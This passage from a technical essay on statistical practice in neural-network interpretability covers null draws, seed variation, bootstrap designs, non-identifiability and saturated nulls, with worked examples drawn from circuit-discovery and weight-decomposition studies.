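If a researcher can run only five draws and has good reason to think the null scores are Gaussian, a t-test can allow for this uncertainty by comparing the gap with s√(1 + 1/B), where s is the estimated standard deviation. With five draws, the gap has to be at least 2.3 times s for a one-sided p-value of 0.05. If the mean and standard deviation were known exactly, 1.6 standard deviations would be enough. But five draws are far too few to check whether the scores are Gaussian, and the Monte Carlo test doesn't need that assumption.

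A few draws can be informative when null scores barely vary. The 100 random networks in the place-coordinate experiment had very similar scores, and an average over thousands of parts may also vary little between draws. Researchers still need several draws to find out whether their own statistic is this stable.

### Draws that depend on the trained network

The proof assumes that the trained network and the null draws come from the same distribution if the null hypothesis is true. Rescaled Gaussian noise meets this assumption, even though its norms are copied from the trained network, if the hypothesis is that the trained weights are a random choice among all weights with those norms. The same reasoning works for shuffled entries if the hypothesis takes the values of the entries as given, and for spectrum-matched matrices if it takes the singular values as given.

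Draws made by many small changes are riskier. For example, a researcher might start from the trained matrix and swap random pairs of entries a fixed number of times. With too few swaps, every draw still resembles the trained matrix. Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Monte Carlo testing*, show that the false-positive rate can then far exceed the chosen threshold, even with 1,000 draws.

They also prove that if each change is as likely as its reverse and every draw takes the same even number of steps, the false-positive rate is at most twice the threshold, however few steps there are. There is no such guarantee for an odd number of steps. For shuffled entries, the simplest solution is to generate a complete random ordering for each draw.

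### Picking seeds after seeing the results

Suppose a researcher in the earlier example runs five null draws and reports only the lowest. That draw would score about 0.565 on average, so the reported gap would be about 0.055 instead of 0.02. At least one of the five draws would almost certainly score below 0.62.

Replacing even one draw because of its score can make a false positive more likely. Suppose a researcher runs 19 draws and, if exactly one beats the trained network, assumes that draw was faulty and replaces it. If the trained network is no different from a null draw, the chance of reaching p = 0.05 is 2/21, or 9.5%, almost double the intended 5%. Replacing a draw because its norms are wrong is fine if the rule was written down in advance and doesn't depend on the score.

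Stopping as soon as the p-value looks good and choosing the best of several training runs have a similar effect. A simple precaution is to fix the number of draws and the seeds before the first run, for example seeds 0 to 98.

### One draw in each of many cells

Some experiments use a single null draw in each of many cells, where a cell is one combination of, for example, model, layer and task. DV-Lens did this for its weight edits. If the draws are independent, their errors partly cancel in the average, so the average gap can be quite reliable. With 24 cells and a standard deviation of 0.03 per draw, the standard error of the average is 0.03/√24, or about 0.006.

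The gap in each cell is still as uncertain as before. A researcher who ranks the 24 cells by their gaps, or highlights the largest, will partly be ranking the random draws. With one draw per cell, the researcher also cannot tell whether the gaps differ because of the cells or only because of the draws.

Averaging also reduces error less if the cells share a draw. Suppose the 24 cells are measurements on one randomised network, each with standard deviation σ, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + 23ρ)/24. With σ = 0.03 and ρ = 0.5, the average has a standard deviation of about 0.022, not much lower than the 0.03 for a single cell. Reusing one seed in every cell may cause the same problem, since matrices of the same shape can then be identical.

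### Measured variation between seeds

In an appendix figure, Heap and colleagues report error bars from five random seeds for Pythia-70m, the smallest of their five models. These error bars don't separate the effect of the null draw from that of the autoencoder's seed. The paper gives no such error bars for Pythia-6.9b, where the explanation scores of trained and random networks overlapped most. That overlap probably wasn't due to an unlucky draw, because three different null models all showed it. But the study doesn't show how much the scores of large random transformers vary between draws.

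*Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, a 2026 paper that compares image models with brain recordings, repeated its random-weight control with three more seeds. Scores varied more between seeds for ResNet and VGG than for ViT-B/16, but the variation was smaller overall than the gap between pretrained and random networks.

Chanin measured the scoring noise on one fixed autoencoder. Over five repeats, the explanation score averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. Each repeat chose new latents and asked the AI judge again, so the standard deviation includes noise from both. Two single scores would have to differ by about 0.016 to be reliably different. For one version of Targeted Probe Perturbation, they would have to differ by 0.083, almost as much as its average score of 0.094.

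Chanin also trained four variants of an autoencoder with three seeds each, which corresponds to varying the decomposition seed. Only seven of 34 measurements separated the variants better than chance. On nine measurements, a different variant scored best with each of the three seeds.

#### The data sample

The most detailed evidence on data samples comes from circuit discovery, a related method that looks for the connections a network uses for one task. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested circuit discovery with the bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing from the original data with replacement. They ran the whole analysis on each of 100 resamples. Each resample repeats some inputs and leaves out about 37% of the original inputs.

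They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.561. At that value, two circuits with 20 connections each would share about 14. The tasks were to choose a later year than the one in the prompt, to name the right person in a short story, and to match a verb to its noun.

| Model | Later year | Right person | Verb form |
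|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | – | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.69 |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum average of 0.8 over at least 100 resamples for calling a circuit stable. Only one entry in the table meets this standard.

Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average Jaccard index of 0.799. That average excludes the verb task, whose prompts were not paraphrased. On the five combinations of model and task that have results for both resampling and paraphrasing, the averages are 0.43 for resampling and 0.80 for paraphrasing, a larger difference than the one between the overall averages.

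Some of this instability comes from the networks themselves. When Méloux and colleagues measured each connection's effect exactly, the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. With a popular approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. The final step keeps some connections and drops the rest, so small changes in the measured effects can produce different circuits.

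The settings mattered too. The researchers produced 330 circuits for GPT-2 small on the later-year task by varying several settings at once. Of the 464 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only about 44 appeared in at least half of the circuits. Unlike a seed, a setting is a choice, so researchers can hold it fixed or report the results for each option.

Méloux and colleagues analysed the same trained networks throughout and used no randomised ones. Their results therefore show how much an analysis can depend on its data, but not how much it would vary between training runs or null draws. VPD might be more stable because it trains on billions of tokens, but nobody has published a comparable test of it.

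#### The training run

Variation between training runs can be larger than the error bars researchers usually report. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a language model repeatedly, changing only the seed. The test had 1,000 questions, which implies a sampling error of ±3.4 percentage points. Variation between runs was about twice as large, and an error bar based only on the questions does not include it.

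A different seed can even reverse a conclusion. *Phantom Gains* (2026) studied language models that train on their own answers. With a method based on majority voting, it counted the problems that a model newly solved after training and those that it could no longer solve:

| Seed | Newly solved | No longer solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 11 |
| 1 | 19 | 29 |
| 2 | 18 | 24 |

Seed 0 alone would suggest that the method works. The researchers had originally tested seed 0 on more problems than the other two seeds, so they recalculated its result on the same 175 problems. This ruled out the choice of problems as the cause of the reversal.

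Networks with similar scores can also use different mechanisms. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times. All six copies learned to retrieve a code from earlier in the text, but each used different attention heads. A claim that a particular head or subcomponent does a job may therefore hold for only one network, even if every network learns the task.

### Claims about one network

A researcher who compares one trained network with 99 null draws has seen many random networks but the result of only one training run. A small p-value supports the claim that this network differs from the null draws, but not a claim about what training usually does, even with another 900 null draws.

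Sometimes a claim about one network is enough. A company checking a model before release doesn't need to know how other training runs would have turned out, but researchers studying how transformers learn do.

For many large models, only one training run is public. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) had only one run for one training stage of a Tulu 3 model. The only available comparison came from two runs of a different training method, so the paper uses it as a rough reference, not as a measure of how much that stage varies between runs.

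### A design with several training runs

A stronger experiment might use five training runs and 19 null draws for each:

1. Train five networks with the same settings and different seeds.
2. Generate 19 null draws from each network, matched to that network's own norms.
3. Decompose every network and null draw in the same way, with a fresh decomposition seed each time.
4. Score all of them on the same documents with the same judge.
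5. For each training run, subtract the average null score from the trained score.

The result is five paired gaps. In this invented example, the first network is the one from the earlier example:

| Training run | Trained score | Average null score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.03 |

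The average gap is 0.03 with a standard error of 0.007, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.05. The first network could not be distinguished from its null draws, but the five runs together are good evidence that training raises the score. Treating the trained and null scores as unrelated groups would increase the standard error to 0.013. Pairing gives a smaller error because networks with higher scores also have higher-scoring null draws, perhaps due to their norms.

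Spreading the null draws over several training runs is a much better use of computation than concentrating them on one. Ignoring other sources of chance, the variance of the average gap is

σ_run²/R + σ_null²/(R·B),

where R is the number of training runs, B is the number of null draws per run, σ_run is the standard deviation of the true gap between runs, and σ_null is the standard deviation between null draws. Suppose σ_run is 0.02 and σ_null is 0.03. One run with 99 null draws has a standard error of 0.020, while five runs with 19 null draws each have one of about 0.009. Both designs need 100 decompositions. By the earlier cost estimate, the four extra training runs would together take less computation than a single VPD decomposition.

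### The hierarchical bootstrap

The paired calculation treats the documents as fixed. A hierarchical bootstrap can include variation from the documents by resampling at each level of the experiment:

1. Choose five training runs at random with replacement, so that some may appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each chosen run, resample its 19 null draws with replacement.
3. Resample the documents with replacement, and use the same selection for every trained and null network.
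4. Calculate the average gap.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Pairing helps only if each null draw stays with its own training run and both sides of the comparison use the same documents. Resampling individual tokens would make the interval too narrow, because tokens from the same document are correlated. If each network has several decompositions, researchers can resample those too. This procedure re-scores existing decompositions on different documents, so researchers would have to run new decompositions on different text to measure how much the text used for fitting matters.

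The bootstrap works poorly with very few training runs. With three runs, there are only ten different selections, and the bootstrap underestimates the spread between runs by about 18% on average. With five runs, there are 126 selections and the underestimate is about 11%, so the t-based interval is worth reporting as well. *Phantom Gains* had only three seeds and reported the range of results instead of combining them into one p-value, which is sensible for so few runs.

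Researchers need to save the score for every document, null draw and decomposition, because averages are not enough for this analysis. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares small language models with brain recordings, could not run a hierarchical analysis over seeds, participants and stimuli because its scoring software returned only combined scores.

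## What a comparison with a null can and cannot establish

Suppose several training runs, each with enough null draws, show that VPD needs fewer active subcomponents on trained networks than on randomised ones at equal error. A researcher might then reason as follows:

1. The method scores better on trained weights than on null draws.
2. The null draws match the trained network in everything irrelevant to the claim.
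3. The score measures what the claim is about.
4. Therefore, the parts are learned mechanisms.

The comparison alone supports a narrower conclusion, which is that the score depends on something the null destroyed.

The structure that a null destroys may not have been learned. For example, some researchers initialize networks with orthogonal matrices, whose singular values are all equal. Gaussian noise with the same norm has a wide range of singular values, so the spectrum of such a network would differ from that of its norm-preserving Gaussian null even before training.

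### A real gap that says little

A score can be far above the null and still be too low to support the claim. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran circuit discovery on GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of settings offered by published software. The task was to complete a sentence with the right person's name, and 7,561 of the combinations produced a circuit.

On average, two circuits overlapped about 45 times as much as random circuits of typical size would. But the chance overlap is only about 0.3%, so two circuits can greatly exceed it and still have little in common. The median pair had a Jaccard index of 0.04.

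Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a statement about which layers produce the behaviour and how many components take part. Pairs of circuits gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common to late layers. The circuits also barely agreed beyond chance on which examples they got right, so they weren't interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

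This example covers one model and one task, and its method is not a weight decomposition, but it shows why a report needs to include both the trained network's result and its distance from the null. Two VPD runs may agree far more than random directions do and still disagree about most of the network.

### Properties that the null fails to match

The same study shows how an unmatched property can reverse a comparison. Mahale also generated random circuits of the same sizes as the discovered ones. Pooled across all sizes, the random circuits led to different statements 68% of the time, compared with 73% for the discovered circuits, which makes circuit discovery look less consistent than chance.

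The cause is circuit size. A random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component of the model, so all such circuits lead to the same statement, and their agreement lowers the overall disagreement rate for random circuits. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the discovered ones disagreed 27% of the time and the random ones 42%. Matching the random circuits to the discovered ones in size was not enough, because the overall rate still included comparisons between small and large circuits. A total L0 over 24 matrices could hide a similar problem, so researchers should also compare the matrices one by one.

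Which properties are irrelevant depends on the claim. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* examined the links between autoencoder latents in two layers of the language model Qwen3-1.7B. The top 1% of latents in the later layer received 42.7% of the total link weight, far more than after the weights were shuffled. The link weight was about as concentrated in the original model as in versions trained with reinforcement learning, so a researcher who looked only at the trained versions might wrongly credit the concentration to that training.

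The shuffled null could test whether the links were more concentrated than expected by chance. A claim about one stage of training needs a comparison with the model just before that stage. For example, if a decomposition of a fine-tuned model beats its random-weight nulls, that result doesn't show what fine-tuning in particular contributed.

### Scores that measure something else

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) describes a direct check of whether a score depends on an explanation's content. The explanations are curves showing how each input feature affects a model's prediction. The check shuffles the values along each curve, which keeps the size of every effect but destroys its connection to the feature. If the shuffled explanation still scores well, the score measures something other than the explanation. In a graded version of the check, adding noise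 steadily lowered the scores of all four explanation methods until they fell below the score for always predicting the model's average output.

For a weight decomposition, researchers could swap explanations between subcomponents that are active equally often and rescore them. This would probably catch cases like the latent for "cou", which scored 0.946 with an explanation about gratitude.

A score can also detect a real change that has little to do with the parts the claim is about. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* found that supervised fine-tuning shifted the strongest links between latents by more than the difference between repeated runs. It could also detect a shift with a random set of latents, so the detection is not evidence about the learned latents. Korznikov and colleagues' results with partly random autoencoders raise the same concern about several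 standard scores.

The paper then tested whether the shifted links reflected a changed mechanism. The latents with shifted links clearly matter, since intervening on them had about 12 times the average effect of intervening on matched random latents (3.5 times by the median). But the test of whether these effects were specific to a training stage gave reversed results in two of its three versions, and the third version failed a quality check. The paper therefore claims that the structure changed, but not that the mechanism did.

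In an example from VPD, two ways of measuring the same thing disagree. The language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed predicts a closing angle bracket after the text "< u , v" with a probability of 0.547. Deleting a group of attention subcomponents in the second layer reduces this to 0.015, so the group is clearly important. Bushnaq and colleagues also deleted the group from a small circuit they had extracted for this prediction. The probability stayed at about 1 when everything outside the circuit was switched off, but fell to about 0.02 with adversarial masks. A researcher who used only the first circuit test would conclude that the group does nothing, and adding null draws would not correct the mistake.

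### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts such problems into four kinds. According to the paper, null models address much of the mismatch between measure and claim, and ordinary statistical practice addresses estimation error. The table applies the paper's categories to weight decomposition.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | What a null contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
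| Estimation error | The result depends on the seed, data or settings, or on uncorrected multiple tests | Two decomposition seeds give different parts | Shows how much null scores vary, but not how much the trained network's score does |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the allowed form fits badly | No small set of rank-one parts reproduces the behaviour | Nothing |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Either of two parts can do the job alone | Nothing |
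| Mismatch between measure and claim | The score measures something other than what the claim is about | A probe reads information that the embeddings already contained | Often exposes the mismatch |

Misspecification shows up in the reconstruction error. With only the important subcomponents switched on, VPD's version of the language model performs as well as a model trained with 11.8% of the original compute. Even if every null draw did much worse, the explanation would leave out a lot of what the model does.

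A comparison with a null can reveal a mismatch only if random weights also score well. The shifted links after fine-tuning are a harder case, because training does cause the shift, but the shift still isn't evidence of a new mechanism.

### Two pathways for one behaviour

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a tiny system to show why non-identifiability differs from the other problems. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if either is 1. The system therefore computes Y = X, and either node alone would be enough to compute it.

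An explanation here is a set of nodes to keep, with the others set to 0. There are four options: keep neither node, only A, only B, or both. To score an explanation e, researchers choose a set of questions about the system and compute the average error

L(e) = average over questions q of D(true answer to q, answer from e),

where D is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, averaged over the inputs. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one option has the lowest error.

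Suppose the inputs 0 and 1 are equally likely. Three options have zero error when judged only on the system's normal output. The other columns below cover cases where an experimenter forces one node to a value. An explanation that leaves a node out predicts that forcing it has no effect.

| Nodes kept | Normal output | A forced to 0 | A forced to 1 | B forced to 0 | B forced to 1 | Average error |
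|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For example, when A is forced to 1, the real system always outputs 1, but the explanation that keeps only B still predicts Y = X, which is wrong whenever X is 0.

If we look only at the normal output, a preference for small explanations rules out keeping both nodes but can't choose between A and B, because the two nodes play identical roles and any rule that treats them alike gives them the same score. A comparison with a null has the same limitation. "Only A" and "only B" both fit perfectly, so they beat any null that treats the nodes alike by the same margin, no matter how many draws there are.

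Forcing the nodes solves the problem because it tests the trained system itself in new ways. Adding tests can only shrink the set of explanations with zero error. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. Until someone finds them, the paper recommends reporting every explanation with zero error, which here would mean saying that either pathway is sufficient.

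VPD's masks do not settle this example either. If A has an importance of 1 and B has 0, the output is right however much of B is deleted. The reverse assignment works equally well, and the sparsity penalty discourages giving both an importance of 1. Two VPD runs could therefore assign the importance of 1 to different nodes and both be correct. The backup test described earlier checks for this situation.

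Deleting two parts separately and together can show whether they are full backups for each other. In the two-pathway system, deleting either node alone changes nothing, but deleting both destroys the behaviour. In the angle-bracket example, Bushnaq and colleagues deleted two MLP subcomponents. The probability of the closing bracket fell from 0.547 to 0.158 without the first, 0.243 without the second and 0.046 without either. Neither part can fully replace the other, so an explanation that left one out would be wrong.

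### How many explanations fit a small network

The problem also appears in networks that learned their behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to test every possible subnetwork, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each of these 85 had, on average, about 536 consistent ways to read its neurons as logic gates, which gives roughly 45,500 interpretations in total.

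They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two XOR algorithms and searching the network for neurons that respond to interventions the same way as each algorithm's steps. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

The median number of interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. Selecting for sparsity didn't narrow the explanations to one.

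These networks are tiny, and the criteria are weaker than VPD's. VPD also requires the parts to add up to the weights and to tolerate partial deletion, so it should rule out many of the alternative explanations. We don't know how many remain in a language model, and a null comparison can't show this because all the alternatives describe the same trained network.

### When the trained network does not beat the null

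A tie with the null has at least three possible explanations: the network has no structure of the relevant kind, the experiment is too small to detect it, or the measurement does not work.

More null draws do not always help with a small experiment. In the earlier example with five training runs, the gap was clear only when all five runs were considered together, and extra null draws for the first run would not have revealed it.

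*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* reports that none of the five reinforcement-learning runs in the comparison shifted the links between latents by more than the runs differed from each other, although reinforcement learning had improved the model's accuracy on its task. The same measurement detected supervised fine-tuning, so it can detect some changes. The paper reports only that it detected no change from reinforcement learning, and does not claim that there was none.

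Claiming that there is no meaningful gap requires an equivalence test. Researchers decide beforehand on the smallest gap that would matter, then check whether the confidence interval excludes gaps of that size or larger. If a gap of 0.04 would matter, an interval from −0.01 to 0.03 would support a claim of no meaningful gap, but an interval from −0.05 to 0.07 would not, even though both are centred on 0.01.

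### A null that is too high to beat

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes several broken measurements from research on how language models refuse requests and make moral judgements. One scored, from 0 to 1, how much of a direction in the activations lies inside a three-dimensional "moral" subspace. The null used random directions with the same covariance as the activations.

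On Qwen2.5-7B, the 95th percentile of the null was 0.92. Reblitz-Richardson calls this null saturated because almost nothing can stand out against it. This happened because a single activation dimension held most of the variance. Nearly all random directions with the same covariance point along that dimension, and the moral subspace partly does too.

| Model | 95th percentile of the null | Variance in the largest dimension | Effective dimensions | Effective dimensions after rescaling |
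|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 59% | 1.0 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 32% | 1.5 | 89 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.26 | 1.4% | 43 | 94 |

The number of effective dimensions is (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)²/(λ₁² + λ₂² + …), where each λ is the variance along one principal direction. For example, ten equal variances give 10, while one variance of 100 and nine of 1 give about 1.2.

Reblitz-Richardson's main remedy is to rescale every dimension to the same variance before computing both the directions and the null. On OLMo, which never had the problem, the conclusion was the same with and without rescaling, which is some evidence that the remedy is safe. But rescaling can remove real structure. In one case, the refusal direction scored above its controls after rescaling (0.20 against 0.10) but below them after deleting the dominant dimensions instead (0.21 against 0.45–0.55). Reblitz-Richardson recommends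 changing the prompt format or measurement position in such cases, because no repair of the null can be trusted.

Matching the covariance was supposed to make this null fairer. A null for weight decomposition that matches the activation covariance to correct the output scale could have the same problem. L0 also saturates if a null network's output barely depends on its decomposed matrices, which the K₀ check is meant to catch.

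### A positive control that scored below the null

The same measurement failed differently on OLMo at the last token before the model's reply, where Reblitz-Richardson measured its decision to refuse. The positive controls were moral directions that had not been used to build the subspace. They should lie largely inside it, but they scored only 0.40 to 0.47, below the null's 95th percentile of 0.557.

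The activations at this position have only about 14.7 effective dimensions. A random direction in so few dimensions would typically score about √(3/14.7), or 0.45, on a three-dimensional subspace, so the positive control did no better than chance. Rescaling lowered the null only slightly, to 0.52. Even moral directions score low at this position, so a low score for the refusal direction would not show that refusal is separate from moral judgement.

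Reblitz-Richardson proposes checks that would also suit weight decomposition:

- **Put the null, the measurement and the positive control on one scale.** If the positive control is not above the null, a low measurement is uninformative. A null close to the maximum possible score is also a warning.
- **Check a second outcome that the same intervention should change.** On Llama, swapping the content of requests had erratic effects on refusal but consistent effects on moral judgement. The intervention worked, but the model already refused 83–100% of the requests, which left little room for an increase.
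- **Calculate the smallest detectable effect before running the experiment.** For the Llama refusal data, the confidence interval for one ratio ran from −2.3 to 4.9, and no feasible sample could have narrowed it enough. A negative result should come with this detection limit.
- **Set both a lower and an upper limit for sums that have a known total.** On OLMo, the contributions of the model's parts added up to 3.05 times the true value because the calculation skipped a normalisation step. The original check required only at least 0.90, so it passed. Including the normalisation gave 0.9999.

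The evidence for these checks comes from one research programme, which demonstrates each failure on only one or two models. Reblitz-Richardson also notes that the paper can include only failures that someone caught. The checks take little compute compared with decomposing a null draw.

### Objections to requiring a null

Random networks also compute something, and a decomposition that finds parts in one may be describing its computation correctly. Some networks do useful work with weights that look random, such as reservoir networks and image classifiers trained in the "lazy" regime. A decomposition that fails to beat a null is therefore not necessarily wrong. A researcher who claims only that the parts are faithful to the network needs ablation tests but does not have to beat a null. Beating a null is necessary to support the claim that training produced the parts or their sparsity.

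Other researchers may object that better methods matter more than statistics, and they would be partly right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out in response that many improvements to methods, such as random baselines and limits on probe capacity, were statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. But adversarial masks ruled out VPD's lookup-table decompositions, which more null draws could not have done. Misspecification and non-identifiability also need a better class of explanations or better interventions. A researcher who suspects either problem and has a limited budget should probably work on it before running a hundred null draws.

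A third view is that usefulness is the real test. If editing a subcomponent fixes a model's behaviour without side effects, it may not matter whether the subcomponent is the one true mechanism. Méloux and colleagues consider this view reasonable, and it makes non-identifiability much less of a problem. For example, Bushnaq and colleagues found that their six-subcomponent circuit for "The princess lost" also predicts "her" after "The lady lost", so it is useful for both prompts despite being incomplete.

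A claim of usefulness still needs a comparison with a null. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, partly random autoencoders worked about as well for editing facts as fully trained ones, so successful editing was not evidence that the trained latents were special. Weight edits need the matched controls described earlier for the same reason.

Exploratory work may not need a null. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts research that generates hypotheses, and it would be unreasonable to require thousands of GPU hours of null decompositions before anyone looks at a subcomponent. But researchers often present exploratory findings as claims later without further testing. They can avoid this by labelling the findings as exploratory and testing the important ones on new text, with the statistic and the null chosen in advance.

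### Evidence for different claims

The evidence a researcher needs depends on the claim. In the table, "planted mechanisms" are known rank-one parts that the researcher adds to a null draw.

| Claim | Null | Positive control | Ablation or edit | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parts reproduce the network's output | Not needed | Not needed | Low error under random and adversarial masks | New text |
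| This network is sparser than its weight norms explain | Norm-preserving, at equal relative output error | Planted mechanisms | Not needed beyond the masks that measure the error | At least 19 null draws and several decomposition seeds |
| The sparsity depends on the trained directions | Spectrum-matched, at equal relative output error | Planted mechanisms | Not needed beyond the masks | At least 19 null draws and several decomposition seeds |
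| Training usually produces this sparsity | Norm-preserving nulls and the initial network | Planted mechanisms | Not needed beyond the masks | Several training runs, each with its own null draws |
| Fine-tuning created this part | The model before fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with a known effect | Deleting the part removes the new behaviour | Repeated fine-tuning runs |
| This part does a particular job | Random parts with similar norms and activity | A toy model with a known mechanism | Deleting or editing the part changes that job and little else | New prompts and a second decomposition |
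| No other part can do this job | No null can show this | A toy model with a built-in backup | Single and joint deletions, and forced activations | Other seeds and methods find no alternative |
| The network has no learned structure of this kind | A null that is not saturated | Planted mechanisms of the smallest size that matters | Not needed | Enough training runs and null draws for an equivalence test |
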